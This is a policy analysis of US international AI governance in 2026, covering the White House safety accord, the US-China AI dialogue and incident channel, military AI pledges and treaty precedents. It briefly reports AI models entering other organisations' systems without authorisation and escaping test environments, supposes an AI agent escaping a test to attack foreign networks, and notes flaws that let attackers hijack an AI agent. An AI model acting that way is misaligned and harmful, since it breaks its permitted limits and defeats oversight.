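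But the industry is divided. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, and as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters. His reputation among them limits how much his advocacy can help, because some people in the White House will like an international proposal less if it looks like his idea.

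### Congress agrees about China more than about safety

Competition with China is producing unusually broad agreement in Congress on AI legislation, according to *Newsweek* reporting summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026). This agreement is most visible on chips. In November, allegations of espionage involving Nvidia led to Huang's departure, which Business Standard reports emboldened China hawks in Congress to renew their push for stricter export controls. The Commerce Department then issued a rule that would require licences for advanced American chips at data centres in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule targets Chinese companies' use of American chips offshore.

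There is much less agreement on testing AI models. The Congressional Research Service describes two proposals that were before Congress in July 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act contains rules on transparency, assessment and security testing. The Service says the basic choice for Congress is whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or require tests by law.

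A law requiring companies to test their AI models would let American diplomats commit the United States to testing it could enforce. At present they can report that companies have promised to test, but they can't guarantee that the companies will. The law could also make diplomats less flexible, since they would be reluctant to accept anything stricter than Congress had just passed.

Congress's hostility to China therefore makes an agreement with Beijing politically risky, but it makes security arrangements with allies easier to defend. A narrow safety agreement that required trust in Chinese promises would face more resistance in Congress than a broad agreement among allies.

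### What voters have shown they care about

Voters have put pressure on AI policy mainly through data centres. *Newsweek* reported that a nationwide backlash was forcing candidates to take positions on an unfamiliar subject. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure on the ballot. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026).

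These votes show that politicians can lose elections over AI, which makes it harder for the White House to dismiss every critic of the industry. They are not evidence of how voters view international agreements, because opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and pollution, all of which local governments can act on.

An opinion poll on an AI treaty would constrain a president much less. Respondents don't have to give anything up to say yes, and those who like the idea of a treaty may still dislike foreign inspectors or higher prices. Few people choose a president because of AI diplomacy. A president who wanted an agreement could use a favourable poll as political cover, but one who didn't could ignore it until an accident made the subject urgent.

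### The change of tone in autumn 2026

On 14 September, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Fifteen days later, he sat with technology executives in the White House as they signed an agreement on AI safety.

Meanwhile, AI safety had become harder to dismiss. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists disclosures from three of the accord's signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI reported models that reached beyond their test environments. These incidents fit the administration's existing concern with cybersecurity, so an official could take them seriously without accepting any claim about human extinction.

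The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, commits Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to four layers of control:

- Controls within the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and guard against unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
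- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the work.

The Accord is domestic and voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reads it as a decision to stay with self-regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance used the ceremony to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later. Basu reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks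 to Trump's leadership.

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). That is very different from "hoax", but his condition about China is the same as the Action Plan's.

### One disputed word in Shenzhen

On 19 November, Trump spoke to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen, China. He said that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements, which governments had to manage very carefully. Press accounts differ on what he said the United States opposed. Hürriyet Daily News has "any form of globalist regulation", whereas IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) has "any form of robust regulation". Bloomberg's report, as published by Business Standard, also has "robust".

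If Trump was objecting to the "globalist" part, he was rejecting rules from international bodies, which the United States had already been doing for over a year. He could still accept strong American laws, or perhaps a deal with a few governments. If he was objecting to the "robust" part, he was rejecting strict rules of any origin, including those of Congress, and would accept only weak or voluntary measures.

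Two of the three accounts have "robust", but they may not be independent. IANS relied on reports from the White House press pool, a small group of journalists who share their notes with other outlets, and Bloomberg may have used the same notes. "Globalist" fits Trump's usual vocabulary better, but a listener who expected that word could have misheard him, so only a recording can settle which word he used.

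The rest of the sentence is the same in all three accounts. Trump also opposed "anything to control and stifle SI" and said that the United States would not allow it. Under either reading, a binding international limit on American developers was unacceptable to him in November 2026. The disputed word matters more for the voluntary standards and domestic laws that a later agreement might build on.

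### What the companies offered next

On 30 November, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each went further than the Accord. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to set the limits. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable.

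In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced steps that Anthropic would take alone. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI capabilities research.

Critics doubt both the training delay's effect and the motives behind it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Before the announcement, more than a thousand people had signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Kratsios's complaint that a focus on safety entrenches incumbents suggests another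 possible motive, since a limit at the frontier hurts a leading company less if it also holds back everyone trying to catch up.

The motives may matter less to Washington than the result. If all the leading American companies accepted a limit, the White House could no longer object that an agreement would burden unwilling American firms, but it could still object that Chinese companies would carry on. OpenAI's proposal is a plan for companies, so answering that objection would require either Chinese companies or the Chinese government to take part.

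On 3 December, the companies that signed the Accord met the task force and agreed that by 31 December each would form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, adds that they committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and would aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

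### Do domestic promises make foreign ones easier?

Once American companies have outside auditors, the United States can more easily sign an international text that recommends them, because those companies would have to change almost nothing. It could sign without slowing anyone down, and could present the text as the spread of an American model. The drawback is that such a text would add little to what American companies already do. It might still be useful if it led companies elsewhere to adopt the same controls.

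The voluntary form also creates problems. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different sets, and a foreign government would not know which one to copy. The American government can't promise that the companies will keep pledges that aren't legally binding. Officials who believe, like Sacks, that the industry has accepted responsibility may see less need for any agreement.

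American policy therefore changed more at home than abroad that autumn. Between September and December, the president went from calling the gravest fears a hoax to having his own task force set deadlines for safety audits. His position on international control throughout remained the one Kratsios had stated in New Delhi.

### Conditions for American agreement

The doctrine, the domestic pressures and the record of signatures suggest seven conditions under which this administration would agree to an international arrangement on AI safety, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

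| Condition | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| No international body gains authority over American AI policy | Kratsios's speeches; the vote against the UN panel | Strong |
| Duties are voluntary and add little to what American companies already do | Executive Order 14409; the Accord; the New Delhi wording | Fairly strong |
| American companies do not fall behind Chinese ones | The Action Plan; Trump's remark on guardrails | Moderate: officials often say so, but the record offers no clean test |
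| The United States gains customers or allies | The New Delhi signature; Pax Silica | Moderate: only one of these texts came from another government |
| Leading American companies do not object | The postponed order of May 2026 | Moderate: one domestic case, with second-hand reports |
| The danger is a security threat, such as hacking | Executive Order 14409; the role of intelligence officials | Good for domestic policy, weak for international texts |
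| The agenda covers few subjects | Kratsios's complaints about climate and equity | Weak |

Meeting the first two conditions is not enough to win United States support. The International AI Safety Report and the military principles from A Coruña met both, but Washington still refused to support them, perhaps because it had little to gain from either.

The conditions are also specific to this administration. The Biden administration signed texts that would not meet several of them, and a later president could drop them all. Trump could too, as he called off an order on the day he was due to sign it. The condition about China is likely to last longest, because Congress shares it.

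## Which narrow subjects has the United States agreed to, and what came of them?

An agreement with China can meet the administration's condition about competition, because China accepts the same duty. Between November 2024 and November 2026, two American presidents reached four understandings on AI with Xi Jinping, China's leader, but put none of them into a treaty. The United States also helped found the network of AI safety institutes, then took a smaller part in it. The understandings and the testing network are closer to the narrow agenda that reformers propose than most declarations the United States has signed or refused.

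### Lima, November 2024: nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, two months before Biden left office and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published summaries of the meeting, so each can quote it back to the other.

The pledge required almost nothing new of the United States. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. That promise was broader than the one in Lima because it also covered the information the president relies on. China gave up more, at least on paper. In Lima it matched the position of the United States, Britain and France, as American officials had publicly urged it to do earlier in 2024.

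The leaders didn't address what AI may do before the decision. Software could analyse the radar data, estimate the chance that an attack is real and recommend a response, leaving a leader a few minutes to agree or disagree. This would still count as human control under the Lima text. The leaders also didn't provide any way to check compliance. An inspector would need access to nuclear command systems, which are among each country's most closely guarded secrets.

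### Beijing, May 2026: a promise to talk

In May 2026, Trump made the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. In Beijing, he and China's leader discussed guardrails for AI. According to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, they had "constructive exchanges" on the subject and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue.

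The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) presents the visit mainly as a success for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, finds "a mutually useful ambiguity" in the two governments' accounts, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine for the whole relationship. On AI, the Chinese announcement included no agenda, date or list of participants. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists in US-China technology relations, treats the new channels as a promise that may not be kept.

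The choice of negotiators has mattered. Under Biden, the United States and China held one round of AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, that round was approached as diplomacy and scientific exchange. Trade negotiators now coordinate AI discussions, according to the same analysis, because they meet often and have a stable channel. The analysis predicts that the talks will lean towards trade and cover export controls as well as the governance of models.

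China's Commerce Ministry said the United States and China discussed AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, held in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had described the planned meeting as the first US-China dialogue on AI under Trump.

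### Washington, September 2026: a dialogue and an alarm

Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the most practical of the four understandings. The two governments established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

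*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official accounts, which match almost word for word apart from two differences. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by" November, while the Chinese government wrote "in" November. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text the next day called it AI throughout. The name hardly matters for safety, but the discrepancy shows that an American description of what Xi accepted may not match what China is willing to publish.

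The gaps in the incident channel are more serious. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, writes that the White House didn't define an incident. At talks before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. That would exclude most accidents and let each government judge what threatens it. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what notice each side would give. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the public statements as of 17 November still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

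Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. But when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

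Neither government presents the dialogue as the start of a wider regime under joint leadership, though for opposite reasons. Stan reports that Kratsios welcomed diplomacy but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after the summit, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), the spokesperson replied that China would keep talking to Washington but wanted the UN to remain the main channel.

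### Shenzhen, November 2026: military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had made an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as first describing a deal under which people would always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

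These are different promises. If a general approves an operation in which a thousand drones then pick their own targets, the operation satisfies the second version because a human was involved in launching it. But it may well break the first, because the drones make military decisions with no human taking part. Bessent didn't define "major" either, so a cyberattack that disables a port could count as major or routine.

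The Chinese account contains no such pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This describes what Xi wants, and mentions neither military decisions nor Trump's consent. The leaders may have agreed to more in private than China published. But both governments published the Lima promise, while only an American official described the one in Shenzhen, so the Shenzhen promise would be much harder to quote back to Beijing.

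Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* more than a week later that neither side had explained how the pledge would work. Compliance would be hard to check even if both sides cooperated. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a targeting program waits for an officer to press a button, and an engineer could remove that step with a software update.

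| Meeting | US account | Chinese account | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, Nov 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | AI's role in warning and advice; how to check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Mainly a set of economic deals | The governments will hold a dialogue on AI | Agenda, date and participants |
| Washington, Sep 2026 | "SI" dialogue, next exchange by November; incident channel | "AI" dialogue, next exchange in November; incident channel | Which incidents count; what notice to give; who answers |
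| Shenzhen, Nov 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions | Xi wants AI to stay under human control | What "major" and "involved" mean; how to check |

### Did the dialogue meet in November?

It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese authorities, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*, a Chinese financial news report. Bessent said in the 10 November speech that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's account of that meeting nor Reuters' report of the CNBC interview mentions a separate session on AI.

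Officials may have met without announcing it, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. A meeting of experts would be more useful than a conversation between leaders, because someone has to define what counts as an incident and decide who answers the phone.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan their fourth meeting of the year. The main unfinished business between them is trade, including the tariff truce and proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods. Any progress on AI safety in Miami will probably come from their meeting, since the G20 as a whole seems unlikely to make any. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had hollowed out the summit's agenda, and Stan notes that Washington has asked the group not to govern AI.

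CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes analysts' doubts that the good will can last, given the unfinished tariff deal and new American restrictions on AI chips. The Commerce Department announced those restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, but the meeting went ahead. This suggests that each government can tolerate a good deal of hostility over other issues while it talks about AI risks.

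### What would a working alarm require?

One proposal is for each government to report serious AI incidents to the other within about 72 hours, a deadline already used in domestic law. Organisations in the EU generally have 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach of personal data, and New York's RAISE Act gives large AI developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

Three days is long enough to find out roughly what happened, but it may be too long to prevent a misunderstanding. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and broke into the network of a Chinese electricity company, the Chinese defenders would see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide within hours whether it was an attack. They would need a short message at once, even one stating only that the intrusion was an accident and that the Americans were trying to stop it. A fuller report after three days would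 help both countries prevent the next accident.

The deadline also needs a starting point. If it runs from the incident itself, a government could miss it before learning that anything happened. Running it from when the government learns of the incident would leave out any delay by the company. This is a practical problem for Washington because it can pass on only what American companies tell it, and their safety promises are voluntary.

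Governments will also hesitate to report incidents because a warning that a model broke out of its test environment would reveal to a rival how capable the model is, and perhaps how it escaped. A failure to report is hard to detect when the incident stays inside a company, but much easier when it damages someone abroad. The best starting definition of an incident would therefore cover AI systems that enter or damage computer networks in the other country. It would exclude many of the worst dangers, including a laboratory losing control of a model without harming anyone outside. But both governments would have a clear reason to use it, and the victim could sometimes notice that a report was missing.

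Even a well-designed channel fails if no one answers. After American jets shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused a call from the American defence secretary. One hopeful sign in the September agreement is that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The report quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who sees the attention to working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

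### Which technical subjects can rivals share?

Exchanging testing practices poses another problem, because knowledge that makes AI safer can also make it more powerful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) argues that the danger depends on the area of research, so "AI safety" is too broad a category to approve or reject as a whole. For each area, the researchers consider whether cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the partner a chance to do harm. They conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

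Verification mechanisms let one party confirm another's claims about its AI without relying on trust. For instance, a country might show that a data centre did not run a training job above an agreed size, while keeping the model and its data secret. Research on these mechanisms does little to make a model more capable. Both sides also benefit from understanding how they work, because neither will rely on a device or program that it can't examine. The danger comes mostly from installing the equipment later, because a monitoring device inside a data centre could be used for spying.

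Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a developer takes before releasing a model or the information an incident report must contain. They needn't disclose anything about a particular system. A blank incident form with fields for the start time and the affected networks reveals very little, but a completed one is more sensitive, so the governments would have to agree on how much detail to include.

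Tests for dangerous capabilities are a harder case by the same criteria. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains questions and answers that a weapon-maker would want. A rival could also learn from the results what the model can do. Governments could still share how they design such tests, choose experts and tell a real weakness from a badly worded question. Bessent's phrase "best practices for evaluating and testing" is broad enough to include this safer exchange.

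RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon, has urged caution about technical exchange, with good historical reason. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model's behaviour, partly to make AI systems follow human wishes. It then became one of the main methods for turning language models into useful commercial assistants. Someone who classified it as purely safety research in 2017 would have underestimated its value to a competitor.

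Bucknall and colleagues' approach partly addresses this worry, because it involves checking for such effects before any cooperation begins. But an area that looks harmless today may later turn out to be useful for building stronger models. Engineers who meet to discuss a protocol may also explain more than they intended, because conversation is harder to control than documents. A sensible order would be to exchange written procedures first, then do joint research on verification, and leave hands-on testing of each other's best models until much later, if it happens at all.

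Researchers have shown that agreement on the subjects is possible. More than a hundred of them, from 11 countries, contributed to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities in 2025, including people from American AI companies and Chinese institutions. It divides the field into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them once in use. It also identifies areas of mutual interest in which competitors gain by sharing, just as rival aircraft manufacturers gain by sharing safety information. However, it does not bind any government, and most contributors already thought cooperation was a good idea.

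Washington and Beijing have so far taken up only protocols, the easier of the two areas, with the incident channel and the exchange of testing practices. No joint work on verification appears in the published accounts, although neither side can check the promises from Lima and Shenzhen without it.

### The network of AI safety institutes

The testing network is a different test of the narrow agenda because China is not a member. It launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The United States hosted the meeting and was the first chair. The members set out to compare ways of measuring what AI models can do and how they fail, a very narrow and technical subject.

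The Trump administration kept the American institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. Its new tasks were to test whether AI systems posed national security risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to assess the AI systems of foreign adversaries. It also had to protect American companies from burdensome foreign regulation, an unusual duty for a scientific partner of foreign governments.

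In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The United States remained a member. The new name left out the word "safety", which the American institute had already dropped from its own name, but much of the technical work continued.

That work had included three joint testing exercises by mid-2025. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 model to learn how different teams could run comparable tests. Singapore and Japan led the second, which compared safeguards in ten languages and found that they were often somewhat weaker outside English. The third tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. Its published list of participants includes every founding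 member except the United States.

CAISI has continued to work directly with companies, sometimes in parallel with its British counterpart. In 2025 it found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer for a person. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This work required no declaration or summit, and it improved safety more concretely than anything reported so far from the US-China dialogue.

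The network's history supports a modest version of the case for a narrower agenda. Its technical subject and lack of regulatory duties probably helped keep the United States a member after the change of president, but the country did not remain chair or take part in every exercise. A field that interests specialists but offers a president no customers, security advantage or publicity can easily stop being a top American priority.

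### Narrow subject or important rival?

The US-China talks are the strongest evidence so far that narrowing the agenda can work. Trump discussed AI with Xi at three meetings in about six months and agreed to something each time. His administration also continued the approach Biden began in Lima, though it reversed the American position on the International AI Safety Report and the military AI summits.

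A sceptic could reply that China's involvement explains all of this better than the narrowness of the subjects does. The United States wants a direct line to Beijing because China has powerful AI and might mistake an American accident for an attack. It has no similar need for a line to Kenya, however narrow the subject. The testing network and the Safety Report were also narrow, but neither received such attention from the White House.

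American officials think about AI in terms of rivalry with China. Bessent, the minister who would lead the work on the incident channel, has said the "biggest risk" for America on AI is China getting ahead, according to Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September, shortly before the summit, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. After Shenzhen, he still described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

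Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the AI talks to American fears that China was gaining the upper hand. This account flatters Beijing, and no American official has confirmed it. But a country has more reason to talk when its rival could soon catch up, so a narrowing gap might make Washington more willing to discuss risks and even less willing to accept limits.

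The military pledge offers the closest comparison between a broad agenda and a narrow one. In February 2026 the United States and China both refused to sign the principles on military AI in A Coruña. Nine months later, by Bessent's account, their leaders agreed on human involvement in major military decisions. The later pledge was narrower, with one principle instead of 20. It also involved two governments instead of dozens, came from a meeting between presidents and required no signatures. Any of these differences could explain the change, so we can't attribute the Shenzhen pledge to the narrower agenda alone.

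Rivalry does not easily explain which subjects the two leaders chose. It gives them just as much reason to negotiate over chip exports, the size of training runs or the theft of models, where the stakes are higher. On AI safety they settled instead on matters where neither has to slow down or give up an advantage. Most likely, rivalry led them to negotiate, and they were able to agree because the promises required little of them. Choosing a narrow subject helps to keep the demands small, but a limit on training would demand a lot even if it were narrow, and neither president has accepted one.

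The AI talks were also part of a much broader bargain. The leaders were trying to stabilise a relationship that included disputes over tariffs, coal, rare earths, fentanyl and Taiwan, and trade officials ran the AI talks. Both presidents may have accepted a small promise on AI partly because it helped them present the whole visit as a success. If so, a separate international text on the same subject would leave out one of the main reasons Washington agreed to the US-China understandings.

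## What decided whether the United States joined earlier agreements?

The United States has made too few decisions on AI since 2023 for us to tell from those alone what makes it join an agreement. Older agreements on chemicals, climate and weapons are better evidence, because several of them imposed real duties and the American debates over them are much better documented.

### Four legal routes

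American law gives a president four main ways to make promises to other countries, as described in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for Congress (Mulligan, 2023).

Under US law, a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present before the president can ratify it, so 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. Senators can also attach conditions, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. A treaty can bind the United States on nearly any subject. Some treaties work directly as federal law, while others need a separate act of Congress before American courts can enforce them. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer six months after its text was agreed, and the protocol's Kigali Amendment almost six years after.

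Congress can instead approve an agreement through ordinary legislation, with a majority in each house. Presidents have used this route for big trade deals such as the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). A minority of senators can still hold up the bill, since ending debate usually takes 60 votes, but 60 is easier to find than 67. The agreement binds the United States internationally just as a treaty does. Congress can also authorise a class of agreements in advance, as it did in 2018 for sharing data with certain foreign governments, and the president can then conclude each one quickly.

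A president can also make a binding agreement using only the constitutional powers of the office, as with the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. Such an agreement needs no vote, so it can take effect as soon as the governments sign. But it is unclear whether courts would uphold one if Congress opposed it, and a president could hardly use one to create a licensing system for AI developers. A 1961 law also generally bars militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments without a treaty or legislation. It is also unclear whether a targeting program counts as an armament.

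The quickest route is a non-binding political commitment, which a president can make within a day and which does not change American statutes. Since September 2023, the executive branch has had to report the most significant commitments to Congress and publish them, but Congress exempted those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exemption could matter for AI because intelligence officials now run much of AI policy.

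Scholars estimate that more than 90% of the binding agreements the United States makes never go to the Senate as treaties. When the State Department chooses an agreement's form, it considers, among other things, whether the agreement would affect state laws, whether it needs new legislation and what Congress prefers. A binding AI agreement that displaced New York's reporting rules for developers would be hard to make without involving Congress.

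### What a successor can undo

Even a treaty supported by 67 senators has little legal protection from a president who wants to leave it. For most of the 19th century, presidents and Congress ended treaties together. During the 20th century, presidents began to do it alone, and courts have declined to stop them. In 2020, the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that Congress could not even require the president to give it 120 days' notice before leaving a treaty. Their opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts.

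The same lawyers had concluded in 2018 that a president could also withdraw from NAFTA without Congress's approval, because Congress had not restricted withdrawal in the law that approved it. Such restrictions can delay a withdrawal, as one did for several years with the World Health Organization. When Congress authorised membership in 1948, it required a year's notice of withdrawal. Trump gave notice in 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled it before the year was up, and Trump had to give notice again in January 2025.

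Promises that rest on the president's authority alone are the easiest to drop. Trump pulled the United States out of the Iran nuclear deal, a political commitment, less than three years after Barack Obama's government agreed to it.

A domestic law is harder to undo than an international agreement, because only Congress can repeal it. If Congress wrote the duties of an AI agreement into a statute, American companies would still have to obey it even if a later president left the agreement. An unwilling administration could enforce the statute weakly, but the next one could start enforcing it again. Domestic law therefore probably matters more for durability than the form of the international agreement.

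### Montreal and Kyoto

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited greenhouse gases. Both dealt with long-lived gases that no country could control alone, and the United States was a leading source in both cases. Yet the Senate approved Montreal by 83 votes to 0 and never voted on Kyoto.

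In July 1997, the Senate voted on conditions for joining a climate agreement. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the United States should not sign an agreement that would seriously harm its economy, or one that set new emissions limits for it unless developing countries also took on scheduled limits "within the same compliance period". The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes for, none against and five senators not voting. The vote took place five months before the Kyoto text existed, though George W. Bush later cited it as a verdict on Kyoto. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol in 1998 but did not send it to the Senate, and Bush abandoned it in 2001.

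In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) argues that both decisions followed from a rough sense of what the United States itself stood to gain and lose. The Montreal estimates come from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the Kyoto estimates come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Estimate for the United States | Montreal (1985 dollars) | Kyoto (1990 dollars) |
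|---|---|---|
| Benefits if all parties comply | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefits if the United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | About zero |

Sunstein puts the difference between the two costs at $313 billion, but that figure is Kyoto's cost minus its benefits. The difference between the costs is $304 billion. More importantly, the two columns use different methods as well as dollars from different years. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165 and used a low discount rate, which gives distant benefits more weight. Sunstein concedes that the agency may have had an interest in making the agreement look good.

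Even so, only a very large error would reverse either result. Montreal's estimated benefits were about 170 times its costs. Kyoto's cheapest scenario, with worldwide trading in emission permits, would still have cost the United States $91 billion, more than seven times the estimated benefits of $12 billion. That benefit figure is the least certain number, because it depends on an estimate that Kyoto would reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100 and leaves out the chance that the protocol would lead to larger emission cuts later.

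Senators also couldn't have consulted Nordhaus and Boyer's book in 1997, because it was published in 2000. Sunstein claims only that they shared the general impression of high costs and low benefits. The evidence that analysis influenced policy is better for the Montreal Protocol, where a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration.

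The United States gained a lot by acting alone, as the bottom row of the table shows, but it still needed an agreement because its share of the problem was shrinking. The forecast ozone loss for 2100 was 50% with no controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% with the agreement. A leading country may be able to deal with most of a danger alone until others catch up.

### Why industry changed sides on ozone

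CFC makers resisted at first. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, an executive at DuPont, the largest producer, told senators that the idea was pure speculation. But American consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in most sprays. When American diplomats began to seek international controls in 1983, they wanted other countries to copy that ban, which would have required almost nothing new of the United States. The final protocol went further and cut CFCs by half.

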